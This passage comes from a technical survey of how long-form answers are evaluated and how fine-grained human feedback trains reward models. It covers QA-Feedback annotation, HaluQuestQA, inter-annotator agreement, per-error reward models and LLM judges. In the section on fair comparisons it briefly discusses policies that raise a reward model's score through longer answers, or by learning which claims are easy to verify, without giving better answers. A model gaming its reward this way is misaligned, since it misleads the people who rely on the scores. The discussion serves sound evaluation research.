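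For open questions, a specialist can write the list of points an answer should cover. Suppose one lists hormones, genetics and environment as the causes of baldness. Of the two answers that Xu and colleagues showed to their expert, the first would score 2/3 because it omits genetics, and the second, which blamed scalp tension, would score 0 because it omits all three. Specialists may disagree about what belongs on the list, but readers can inspect it.

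Specialists' time is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to list the facts an answer should include. Liu and colleagues extracted facts from popular Reddit answers. For questions without human answers, they had four language models answer and kept the facts that a web search supported. The resulting list lacks any fact that all four models overlooked, so omitting that fact doesn't lower another model's score.

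*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead takes facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and recall gives more weight to highly rated facts. If nitrogen and oxygen had weights of 1 and argon 0.5, an answer that omitted argon would score 2/2.5, or 0.80, instead of the unweighted 0.67. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two language models each write a list of points for every question, and a third merges the lists and separates required points from optional ones. These checklists can also serve as rewards during training.

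FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2025, uses a simpler safeguard against saying too little. The model receives a document and a request that it must answer from that document. Judges first disqualify any response that doesn't adequately address the request. A remaining response counts as accurate only if the document supports all of its claims. A model asked to summarise how a tenant can end a lease therefore gains nothing by replying that the lease has several clauses on the subject. This rule catches evasive answers, but an answer that omits a minor point can still pass. Wang and colleagues, who used FACTS Grounding as a test set, added checklists because claim checks score only what is in a response and can't detect what a full answer should have included.

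### Scores from 2026

The choice of measure can affect whether a model appears to improve. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore's F1 to evaluate Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on five benchmarks. Before any further training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 60.6, the 8-billion one 65.6 and the 14-billion one 67.5. The 8-billion model scored 75.2 on one set of real user prompts but only 39.9 on biographies. Training this model to refuse when it was likely to be wrong cut its average from 65.6 to 30.2. The same change could have looked like an improvement on FActScore, which leaves refusals out of its average.

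Wang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model with an all-or-nothing rule, under which a single unsupported or contradicted sentence fails the whole answer. Only 21% of its answers passed. Luo and colleagues used different prompts and judges, but the rule accounts for much of the gap. The answers averaged 16 factual sentences, and if each sentence independently had a 90% chance of being supported, only 19% of answers would pass. Almost none of the biographies that the models wrote from memory passed, whichever reward Wang and colleagues had used in training, so the rule couldn't separate better models from worse ones. On the checklists, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 out of 1.

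Jafari and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret. Their six models, all fairly small, had a precision of 6% to 14% on biographies of the same 183 people that Min and colleagues had used, whereas ChatGPT had scored 58% in 2023. The gap is more likely due to the passages that the researchers retrieved than to newer models being that much worse. "Not supported" was the most common label for every model and dataset, which suggests that the passages didn't contain most of what the models wrote. Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models are better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

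Their comparison of models under the same conditions is more informative. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 8 claims for every fact on the reference list and GPT-4o mini about 5. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was much lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

### Keeping the comparison fair

A policy shouldn't be evaluated with the same reward model used to train it. Training pushes the policy to raise that model's score, so a higher score doesn't show that the answers got better. In the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers.

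The same problem can arise when one tool is used for both training and evaluation. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to label reasoning steps in their training data as reliable or unreliable, then used it again to measure the result. Their models may have become more factual, but they may also have learned which kinds of claims are easy to confirm with a Google search. A second verifier that uses different evidence, or a human check of a sample, would help distinguish these two effects. Wang and colleagues averaged two judges in their main evaluation, but one of them, GPT-OSS, had also merged the checklists. FACTS Grounding averages judges from three developers, which limits the influence of any one judge's biases.

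Reports of win rates should include ties. Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system retrieved with random Wikipedia paragraphs, and its ROUGE-L score hardly changed (24.4 to 24.2). Volunteers preferred the answers based on the retrieved documents 40% of the time and those based on random paragraphs 33%, with 27% ties. Without the ties, the result would be 55% to 45%, which would look like evidence that retrieval helped. When the system was set to produce more varied text, volunteers preferred the answers based on random paragraphs, 37% to 31%.

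Every comparison should also include the average answer length, the number of claims and the refusal rate. If a trained model scores higher on F1@K but makes twice as many claims, readers need to know that before they credit the feedback for the gain. The evidence used to check claims should stay the same across runs, because search results change. Liu and colleagues saved the full web pages behind their benchmark so that later researchers could check claims against the same text.

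Finally, the test questions should be new to the model. Krishna and colleagues found that at least 81% of ELI5's validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. A program that found the seven most similar training questions and copied their longest answer scored 21.1 on ROUGE-L, almost the same as the longest human answer to the actual question.

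## Collecting feedback by type and place of error

After a developer decides how to measure answers, people have to mark the answers used to train the reward models. Wu and colleagues described their procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, also shows how much the labels can depend on small rules in the instructions.

### The QA-Feedback procedure

The questions come from ASQA, with 3,853 for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. ASQA includes short Wikipedia extracts for each question, and Wu and colleagues used a keyword search to find the passage closest to each extract. The model reads these passages along with the question.

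The researchers first trained T5-large, a small language model, to imitate human answers to 1,000 of the training questions. The model then wrote one answer to each of the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and workers marked those answers.

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Wu and colleagues read about 70 submissions to a five-question qualification test and chose 15 workers. They checked the work and sent the workers comments throughout the collection.

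Each worker saw the question, the passages with every sentence numbered, a human-written answer from ASQA and the model's answer. The worker then had to:

1. Highlight every error in the model's answer, keeping each span as short as possible and limiting it to one piece of information.
2. Label each span as irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent.
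3. Give evidence for some labels. A repetitive span needs the earlier text that it repeats, and an inconsistent one needs the number of the passage sentence that contradicts it.
4. Mark the passage sentences whose information the answer should have included, and classify each as a missing answer, major background or minor background.
5. Rewrite the model's answer to fix every marked problem, with as few edits as possible.

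For example, one model answer states that Arthur Meighen was prime minister of Canada from 1920 to 1926. In fact, he lost the 1921 election and returned for only a few months in 1926. A worker can mark the dates as inconsistent, cite the sentence in the passage about his defeat, and correct the years without changing the rest of the answer.

Wu and colleagues also told workers what information belonged in a response. It should include every answer to the question that the passages support, even one that the human writer had left out. Background information belonged only if it appeared in both the passages and the human-written answer. Under this rule, the opening sentence about gravity in the atmosphere example can be relevant only if the human writer included that information.

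Before training, the researchers merged the five error types into two. They grouped inconsistent and unverifiable facts together because a worker has to read the passages to find either. The second type covers irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text. Incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors.

### Irrelevant text goes unchecked

Each span gets only one label, and irrelevance takes priority. If a worker marks the sentence about gravity as irrelevant, nobody checks whether it is true, so it would get the same label if it falsely claimed that magnetism holds the atmosphere in place.

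The rule saves workers the time of looking up facts that should not be in the answer. But it also makes the number of factual errors found depend on how strictly workers judge relevance. A stricter worker excludes more text from the factual check and so can find fewer factual errors in the same answer.

Irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent spans made up 76% of all marked errors, and factual errors made up 24%. Some of the spans in the first group may also have been unsupported, so the model was not necessarily three times as likely to digress as to make an unsupported claim. The share of spans is also a poor measure of how common factual errors were. The training data has 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 with no error of either type, so 32% of these sentences contained something that the passages didn't support.

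Workers marked 75% of the answers as incomplete, but the missing information was not always important. Of the passage sentences that they listed as missing, 31% contained an answer to the question, 42% contained major background and 27% contained minor background, which the instructions describe as possibly a bit off-topic. An answer to the question about France in 1830 could therefore name both kings, explain the revolution and still count as incomplete because it left out a detail of little interest. Wu and colleagues don't report how many answers lacked only minor background.

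### How agreement set the size of the unit

Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. For example, one worker might mark only the words "carbon dioxide" and the other the whole sentence about the third gas. Both would have found the same error, but a strict comparison of their spans would count this as a disagreement.

Wu and colleagues therefore measured agreement by whether the workers had found an error in the same unit of text. The unit is a sub-sentence for irrelevance, a sentence for factual errors, and the whole answer for missing information. Sub-sentences come from splitting sentences at commas and semicolons. A unit counts as having an error if a marked span overlaps it. The workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, 92% of sentences and 85% of whole answers. Wu and colleagues also used these units to set how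 often each of the three rewards is given.

These are raw percentages, which can look high when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each called 75% of answers incomplete at random would still agree on more than 60% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e \approx q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $q$ is the share of units with an error. Wu and colleagues don't report kappa, but their label counts allow a rough estimate, assuming both workers marked errors at the same rate as in the full dataset.

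| Type of error | Unit | Raw agreement | Units with an error | Chance agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Unsupported fact | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 57% | 0.8 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.6 |

Agreement on missing information was slightly higher than agreement on irrelevance before the correction, and slightly lower after it. The factual estimate may be too high because the published counts leave out sentences whose only problem was irrelevance. If there were 3,000 such sentences, for instance, the estimate would fall to 0.75. Even so, workers seem to have agreed most on facts, where they could point to a passage that settled the question.

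Wu and colleagues also collected overall preferences from the same workers and report lower agreement on these than on any of the three error types. They attribute this to the error types having more concrete definitions. That is plausible, but the paper gives no agreement figure for the preferences. A raw percentage would be hard to compare anyway, because workers could declare a tie, and two people agree by chance less often when choosing among three options than between two.

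### What six minutes buys

Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback costs no more than overall preferences. Each took a worker about 6 minutes per question and cost an average of $1.65, or $16.50 an hour. The base rate was $1.50, plus $0.30 if the worker had at least three passages to read.

Detailed feedback and preferences cost the same per question, but detailed feedback cost four times as much per answer. For detailed feedback, a worker marked and corrected one answer, while for preferences, a worker read four answers and compared all six pairs. The numbers of labels were closer, with about 15,400 sub-sentences and 5,000 sentences labeled in the detailed feedback and about 15,000 comparisons with a winner in the preferences.

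Marking answers to 2,853 questions takes about 285 hours, at about 6 minutes each. Writing the answers from scratch would take about 713 hours, at the roughly 15 minutes per answer that the ASQA researchers reported.

However, the workers marked each answer with a human-written one in front of them, which had taken someone 15 minutes to write. Wu and colleagues say they showed it only so that workers would interpret the question as the ASQA writers had, making the comparison with models trained on those answers fair. They think the method shouldn't need human-written answers in practice. But their instructions define relevant and missing background by reference to the human-written answer. Without it, a developer would have to write new definitions of both, and the experiment doesn't show whether workers would still agree as often or finish in six minutes.

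### Experts marking open questions

QA-Feedback workers could look up every fact in a few supplied passages, but annotators judging answers to open questions from Reddit often have to know the subject. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) therefore hired experts as annotators and built HaluQuestQA, a dataset of 698 questions in physics, chemistry, biology, technology, economics, history and law.

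Each question came with two answers averaging about 100 words, the top-voted Reddit answer and one by GPT-4. The researchers asked GPT-4 to match the length of the human answer, so length could not decide the comparison. They also chose questions posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the Reddit replies.

Candidates needed a degree in the field and first marked ten trial examples. Sachdeva and colleagues then chose three experts per field. The experts highlighted errors of five types and had to give a reason for each:

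- **Question misconception:** the question rests on a false assumption.
- **Factuality:** a statement in the answer is incorrect.
- **Relevance:** removing the text would not harm the answer.
- **Completeness:** the answer lacks detail or leaves out something important.
- **References:** an example, analogy or source in the answer is unhelpful.

Two of these types have no counterpart in QA-Feedback. One is a misconception in the question. These are common in questions from the public, and experts found them in about 40% of the technology and economics questions. One person asked why games look so bad below 60 frames per second, although an expert pointed out that most games run smoothly between 30 and 60. An answer that accepts such a false assumption can mislead a reader even if every fact it states is correct.

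In HaluQuestQA, experts could also mark missing information by highlighting a sentence that needed more detail, or the whole answer if the omission had no natural place. In an example from the instructions, an answer about why alcohol makes the throat feel warm claims that alcohol breaks down a barrier between the stomach and the throat but doesn't explain what the barrier is. An expert can highlight that passage and describe what is missing.

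In HaluQuestQA, both the human answers and GPT-4's scored well on factuality and relevance but worse on completeness and references. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, and Reddit users wandered off topic. In QA-Feedback, most of the marked spans were marked for irrelevance. The models and the error definitions both differed greatly between the two datasets. HaluQuestQA experts had no human-written reference answer that made extra background count as irrelevant.

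The experts also chose the better answer overall, and preferred GPT-4's 81% of the time. On the roughly 15% of questions that several experts judged, their agreement averaged 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, and ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

The average alpha of 0.36 sounds low partly because GPT-4 won so often. Two people choosing independently at that win rate would agree on 69% of pairs, so this alpha corresponds to about 80% agreement. The same calculation gives about 56% agreement for physics and 89% for law, but with only about 15 shared questions per field, the ranking of the fields is not reliable. These figures measure agreement on overall preferences, not how often experts marked the same errors.

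Expert feedback took 15 to 20 minutes per question and cost £3,000 in total, or about £4.30 per question and £2.15 per marked answer. Asking for reasons slows the task, but it lets researchers distinguish errors from matters of taste when they review the labels.

### Testing specific feedback on rewritten answers

Sachdeva and colleagues used the experts' reasons to test whether specific comments help a model improve an answer more than general comments do. The test involved rewriting answers, not reinforcement learning.

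They trained LLaMA2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 90% of 509 answers with completeness labels and kept the rest for testing. The trained model predicted whether each sentence of an answer was complete and, if not, explained what was missing. A second model then rewrote the answer using these comments. In one comparison, the second model received only a request to improve the answer. In another, it also received the generic comment that the answer was incomplete.

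TIGERScore, a 7-billion-parameter language model, checked the answers for errors. The table shows the percentage of answers in which it found at least one. For the rewritten answers, this percentage is an average over three runs.

| Version of the answer | HaluQuestQA | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6 | 34.8 | 22.9 |
| Rewritten without a comment | 1.3 | 20.9 | 10.1 |
| Rewritten with a generic comment | 1.3 | 18.7 | 6.1 |
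| Rewritten with specific comments from the model | 0.7 | 16.6 | 3.8 |
| Rewritten with experts' comments | 2.6 | – | – |

Specific comments gave the lowest error rates on all three datasets, but most of the improvement came from rewriting the answer at all. On ASQA, a request to improve the answer lowered the error rate by 14 percentage points, the generic comment lowered it by another 2, and specific comments lowered it by 2 more.

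The HaluQuestQA sample is too small to rank the model's feedback against the experts'. The percentages match a test set of 51 answers, so over three runs TIGERScore flagged one answer rewritten with the model's comments and four rewritten with the experts' comments. This difference of three answers could easily be chance, though Sachdeva and colleagues present it as their model outperforming human feedback.

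The advantage of specific comments also depended on the model doing the rewriting. With Llama 3 8B, specific comments were again best on ASQA and ELI5. Mistral 7B had an error rate of 10.7% on ASQA with specific comments and 13.5% without comments. On ELI5 the rates were close, at 3.0% and 3.2%. On HaluQuestQA, specific comments did worse than no comments, with 4.6% of answers flagged instead of 1.3%.

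The comments were often misplaced. The trained model flagged the same sentence as the experts in 37% of cases, a neighbouring sentence in 24% and an unrelated one in 39%. An untrained LLaMA2-13B flagged the same sentence as the experts 24% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 25% of the time, although much stronger models have since replaced both. The trained model also invented web references in about 20% of test examples, probably because the experts had included links in their reasons. Generating 20 sets of comments and choosing the one most consistent with the others halved this rate.

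Three annotators compared rewritten answers with the originals on 50 questions per dataset. They preferred the rewritten answer in 92% of cases on HaluQuestQA, 60% on ASQA and 100% on ELI5, but their chance-corrected agreement on ASQA was only 0.02. The annotators did not compare specific comments with generic ones, so the evidence for that difference comes only from TIGERScore.

The researchers also tuned the rewriting model with DPO on the experts' overall preferences. Given the same specific comments, the tuned model had errors in 22.6% of its ASQA answers, compared with 16.6% for the original model. But its average error score was slightly better, at 0.45 instead of 0.51, which suggests that it corrected more of the serious errors.

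### Judging one clause at a time

The most direct evidence on the size of the unit people judge comes from summaries rather than answers. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people agree more when they judge a long summary in small pieces. Of the 162 papers on long summaries it surveyed, only 44 used human evaluation. In 37 of these, people judged each summary as a whole, and 12 reported how well annotators agreed.

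For their own experiment, the researchers had annotators judge whether 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles were faithful to their sources. Some annotators rated each summary as a whole. Others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. Three people scored each summary under each method.

On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. For the biomedical articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, but only from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers prevented the summarisation models from copying long phrases. Copied text is easier to verify, which may explain why the scores were more consistent when copying was allowed. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

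This is good evidence for clause-level judgments as a way to score a summary, but weaker evidence that people agree on where the errors are. If one annotator rejects only the third clause of a 20-clause summary and another rejects only the eighth, both give it 95 points and the standard deviation is zero, yet they disagree about both errors. A reward placed inside an answer depends on agreement about location, which the QA-Feedback percentages measure more directly. Part of the reduction may also come from averaging many yes-or-no judgments, which smooths out individual mistakes. For the stories, the two methods also used different annotators.

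Krishna and colleagues found that annotators took a median of about 41 seconds to judge each clause, so a 20-clause summary would take roughly 14 minutes. To reduce this time, they tested having each annotator judge a random half of the clauses. The scores ranked summaries in nearly the same order as full annotation, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. But the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, biomedical scores varied more than whole-summary ratings did.

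A developer could use the same shortcut to spread factual checks over more answers. It wouldn't work for missing information, since an annotator has to read the whole answer to know that something is missing. Repetition is also hard to judge from isolated clauses.

Another possible shortcut is to highlight the source sentences that might support each clause. Krishna and colleagues tested this with 50 clauses containing planted errors and 50 correct ones. Annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand. Highlights helped with the first few clauses of a summary, but after that the annotators knew the source well enough to find the evidence themselves. Most also said they needed to read the whole document. They found highlights most useful when the summary was largely correct.

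### Planning a new collection

A developer starting today could have a model mark the answers, a possibility Wu and colleagues raised in 2023. Newer projects such as *LFQA-HP-1M* often get detailed judgments from software, while people supply only overall preferences or nothing at all. The developer still needs a set of human marks to check the model against, and someone has to decide what those marks should record.

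The list of error types should depend on the questions. The QA-Feedback types suit ASQA's factual questions fairly well, but a scheme for ELI5 questions also needs a label for false assumptions. Clarity may also deserve a label, because HaluQuestQA experts often mentioned it when explaining their preferences, even though it wasn't one of the five types. Collecting detailed types and merging them later, as Wu and colleagues did, is safer because splitting a broad label requires looking at the answers again.

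The same reasoning favours asking annotators to mark short spans, even if training will use larger units. About 44% of the errors in HaluQuestQA covered less than a sentence. Unlike sentence labels, spans show which words were wrong, and a developer can always convert them into sentence labels later. The developer can choose the training unit after two people have marked the same few hundred answers. If their chance-corrected agreement is good for sentences but poor for sub-sentences, labels for sub-sentences will mostly add noise.

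Letting one label exclude another is harder to undo. In QA-Feedback, the background that workers considered irrelevant lacks factual labels. If the developer later wants fuller answers with more background, there will be few factual labels for the kind of text the model now writes more of. Allowing two labels on one span avoids this problem but requires workers to check every digression. Fact-checking a random sample of the irrelevant spans takes less work and at least estimates how many errors go unlabeled because of the rule.

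The need for experts depends mainly on whether the passages contain all the evidence annotators need. If they do, screened crowd workers can do the work, as the agreement on factuality in QA-Feedback suggests. If annotators have to rely on their own knowledge, experts are worth the extra cost for judging factuality and completeness, but crowd workers could still mark repetition, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

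A human-written reference answer helps annotators agree on how to read an ambiguous question, but it can also make them penalise good information that the reference leaves out, especially on open questions. A list of required points, with a note that other useful background is allowed, would give annotators a shared standard for completeness without leading them to mark everything else as irrelevant. Having annotators judge the same model answers with the reference answer and with the list would show how much of the measured irrelevance comes from the reference rather than the model.

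## Training a reward model for each type of error

Workers mark errors only in the answers they read, but the policy keeps writing new answers during reinforcement learning, so a reward model has to predict what the workers would have marked in those. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of their three error types, and a fourth on overall preferences for comparison. All four started from Longformer-base, a small model that reads long inputs but doesn't generate text.

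### Scoring parts of an answer

Reward models for whole answers usually learn from comparisons, but parts of answers are hard to compare. For example, the third sentence of one answer may explain the July Revolution while the third sentence of another names Louis-Philippe. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that preferences between segments are difficult to collect. It suggests rating or classifying each segment instead, and Wu and colleagues chose classification.

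The relevance model reads the question and the answer, with a marker before each sub-sentence. At each marker, it predicts whether the sub-sentence that follows contains irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The workers' annotations are the training labels. During reinforcement learning, each sub-sentence gets a reward of +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. A sub-sentence with a 51% predicted chance of an error therefore gets the same −1 as one with a 99% chance.

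Before building the labels, the researchers dropped marked spans shorter than five words, which usually carried little information or came from very strict workers. This left 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without.

The relevance model isn't given the passages, because Wu and colleagues reasoned that finding irrelevant text doesn't require them. Their annotation rules make this doubtful, since they define relevant background by the passages and the human-written answer, and the model is given neither. In the atmosphere example, it has to score the sentence about gravity without information about whether the human writer included something similar.

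The factuality model works the same way, except that it scores whole sentences and also takes the passages as input. Its training skips sentences whose only marked problem was irrelevance. Workers hadn't checked the facts in irrelevant spans, so labeling those sentences "no error" could have trained the model to label false claims as correct.

With this solution, the only sentences with irrelevant text left in the training data also contain a factual error, so the model could learn to treat a digression as a sign of falsehood. The model still has to score both true and false digressions during reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report a test for this side effect.

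### Ranking whole answers by completeness

The completeness model gives each answer one score and learns from pairs, using the standard pairwise loss. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that comparisons are more reliable than error labels for judging a full text. However, they didn't ask workers which of two answers was more complete. They built the pairs automatically from the workers' corrected answers:

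1. Match each sub-sentence of the corrected answer to the passage sentence with the most similar wording. The matched passage sentences represent what a complete answer should contain.
2. Have the initial model write four new answers to the question, and match their sub-sentences to passage sentences in the same way.
3. Score each new answer by how well its passage sentences match those of the corrected answer.
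4. Pair the new answers, with the higher-scoring one as the winner.

Suppose the corrected answer draws on passage sentences 2, 5 and 9. A new answer that draws on sentences 2 and 5 would rank above one that draws only on sentence 2. The reward model learns to give the higher-ranked answer a higher score without seeing the corrected answer.

The researchers checked 50 of the matches and found more than 90% of them correct, which they attribute to the initial model often copying from the passages. The method would probably work less well for a model that paraphrases. The method also checks only where information came from, so an answer that copies a sentence about Arthur Meighen but changes the dates would still match that sentence, and the factuality model would have to catch the false dates.

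### How accurate the reward models were

| Reward model | Unit | Training data | Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | 15,438 sub-sentences | Workers' marks | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Sentence | 5,011 sentences | Workers' marks | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | 6,821 pairs | Automatic ranking | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference | Whole answer | 14,981 pairs | Workers' choices | 57.2% of pairs |

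The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but it also has the highest baseline. If errors were as common in the development set as in the training data, always predicting "no error" would score 68% on factuality and 52% on relevance. The factuality model beats its baseline by about 10 points, and the relevance model beats its own by about 17.

F1 scores for detecting errors are nearly equal, at 67.5 for factuality and 68.5 for relevance. As a rough estimate from the F1 and accuracy figures, about 32 out of 100 sentences would contain a factual error. The factuality model would catch 23 of these, miss 9 and wrongly flag 13 others, so more than a third of its −1 rewards would go to sentences with no factual error.

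Wu and colleagues also read a sample of each model's mistakes. All 20 relevance mistakes involved background information. Workers had either accepted background that the model rejected or rejected background closely related to the question. Such mistakes are to be expected from a model that can't see the human-written answer. The model rarely marked a direct answer to the question as irrelevant.

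The factuality model often made mistakes on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages, so a policy that explains facts in its own words will get less reliable rewards than one that copies from the passages. The model did better on the most common factual errors, which were direct answers that contained invented information or the wrong name from a passage. These made up more than 80% of the factual errors that workers had marked, and the model caught more than 80% of them.

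### Completeness and preference accuracy are not comparable

Wu and colleagues think the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% helps confirm that overall quality is more ambiguous than a single type of error. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two models predicted different kinds of labels. An automatic rule ranked the completeness pairs, and it always gives the same result for the same pair. People chose the preferred answers, so those labels also contain careless mistakes and differences in priorities. The 70.9% measures how well the model learned the rule, not how often it agrees with people about completeness. For a fairer comparison, workers would have to judge which of two answers is more complete.

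Disagreement between workers probably doesn't fully explain the low preference accuracy of 57.2%. If two workers chose the same winner 70% of the time and every pair were equally hard, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match 82% of the labels.

The answers in each pair may have been hard to rank, since the same small model wrote all four answers to each question. Jahan and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base, a newer model that also reads text but doesn't generate it, on roughly 3,550 human preferences. With less than a quarter as much training data, it correctly predicted 66% of held-out choices. The answers in their pairs came from different forum users or chatbots, so the better one was probably easier to identify. An accuracy of 57% is therefore not a general limit on learning from overall preferences.

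### Why completeness has one score per answer

Missing information cannot be traced to a particular sentence. If an answer about France in 1830 names Charles X but not Louis-Philippe, every sentence in it may still be relevant and true. Penalising the answer after its first sentence would also be too early, because the next sentence may name Louis-Philippe.

The "fine-grained" rewards of Wu and colleagues are therefore dense for relevance and factuality but not for completeness. The completeness score comes at the end of the answer, like an ordinary preference reward, and differs in granularity only in covering one aspect instead of overall quality.

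A developer could instead reward each sentence for the information it adds. In their experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues scored the text before and after each sentence and used the change as the reward. The same approach to completeness would reward the sentence that introduces Louis-Philippe. If $R(y_{1:j})$ is the score after $j$ of an answer's $L$ sentences, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[R(y_{1:j})-R(y_{1:j-1})\big] = R(y_{1:L})-R(y_{1:0})$$

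where $y_{1:0}$ is the empty answer. The total depends only on the finished answer, so this changes when the policy receives the reward but not how much it receives. The completeness model learned only from finished answers, however, and its scores for partial ones might be unreliable. Wu and colleagues didn't try this for completeness.

### One reward model for several attributes

A developer can train one network to give each answer several scores instead of training separate models. HelpSteer, a common training dataset, contains responses rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings cover more aspects than a single preference label, but each rating still applies to the whole answer.

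They also don't separate factuality from completeness. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), which uses the attributes of a later version of HelpSteer, defines correctness as including all pertinent facts without errors, so missing facts lower the score even if nothing in the answer is false. A low correctness score for the atmosphere answer wouldn't show whether the problem was the false claim about carbon dioxide or the missing argon. According to the same instructions, complexity and verbosity are descriptions, not qualities to maximise. Adding all five scores would reward long and difficult answers.

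In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing reward models contain information about separate attributes. They kept each reward model fixed and trained a small classifier on its internal representation of an answer. For each HelpSteer attribute, the classifier predicted whether the rating was high or low. They also tested harmlessness using a different dataset.

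One of the strongest models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, reached 91% accuracy on harmlessness, 82% on verbosity and 73% on correctness. The baseline, the ordinary chat model Llama 3.1 8B, reached 69% on correctness. When the researchers split correctness into three levels instead of two, GPM-LLaMA's accuracy fell to 52%.

Some of the high scores may mean little, because the classifiers may have always chosen the more common label. That would explain why five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. It could also explain why a 2-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion one tied for the highest correctness score, at 74.5%. The smaller model scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, which fits the researchers' conclusion that reward models often struggle to capture several attributes at once.

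### Language models that judge one aspect at a time

Wu and colleagues warned that their reward models might not work well on ChatGPT's answers, because the reward models were trained on answers from a much smaller model. A developer can avoid collecting new labels by using a general-purpose language model to judge each aspect, but these models judge some aspects much better than others.

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 pairs of responses, some from QA-Feedback. Each pair tests one criterion. In a completeness pair, for example, both answers are faithful to the supplied passages, but one covers more of the necessary information. The conciseness criterion covers both irrelevant and repeated text. The judges saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

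| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 41.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 39.6% | 12.9% |
| SFRJudge-70B, trained for judging | 60.8% | 40.8% | 44.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B, trained to detect unsupported claims | 83.2% | – | – |

The exact percentages in these question-answering results are dated, since newer models have replaced the three general-purpose ones. MiniCheck's result is still useful because it shows that a small specialised model could check facts against passages about as well as o1.

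The general-purpose models did worse than chance on conciseness, probably because they favoured longer answers. The concise answers averaged 116 tokens and the others 281. Telling judges to consider only the relevant criterion helped with conciseness but raised overall accuracy only slightly.

Even correct choices weren't always based on the right criterion. GPT-4o checked the explanations of six judges, and counting only correct choices made for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. The judges usually had the right reason for faithfulness but often not for completeness or conciseness.

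Smaller checks of other prompts show a similar difference. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a language-model judge was 94% accurate on individual facts in long answers, although its definition of an incorrect fact also included omissions and irrelevance. Jahan and colleagues' completeness prompt was about 70% accurate on a set of biomedical questions.

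Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because it usually needs a score for each answer instead of a choice between answers. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, asked models to identify the best of four long answers. On the question-answering part, GPT-4.1 succeeded 58% of the time when it chose directly but 37% when it scored each answer separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 57% to 9%. Accuracy fell mainly because models often gave several answers the same score, which counted as a failure. Claude Opus 4 instead improved from 57% to 66%. Language models produced the benchmark's preference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

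Ties are a problem in training too. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Huang and colleagues also inserted factual errors at different places in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and tested whether models preferred a version with a correct statement in the same place. GPT-4o did worse on longer answers and when the error was in the middle. A reward model that outputs a single number was less sensitive to length but did best when the error was near the end. Scoring each sentence separately might reduce this dependence on position, but the experiment tested only judgments of whole answers.

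## Reinforcement learning with rewards placed inside the answer

The three reward models score different units of text, but PPO needs one reward for each token. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the scores in a formula that assigns each score to the last token of the text it applies to.

### The reward for each token

The policy first writes a whole answer. The reward models then score it, and the token at position $t$ receives

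$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

- $K$ is the number of reward models, here three, and $k$ picks out one of them.
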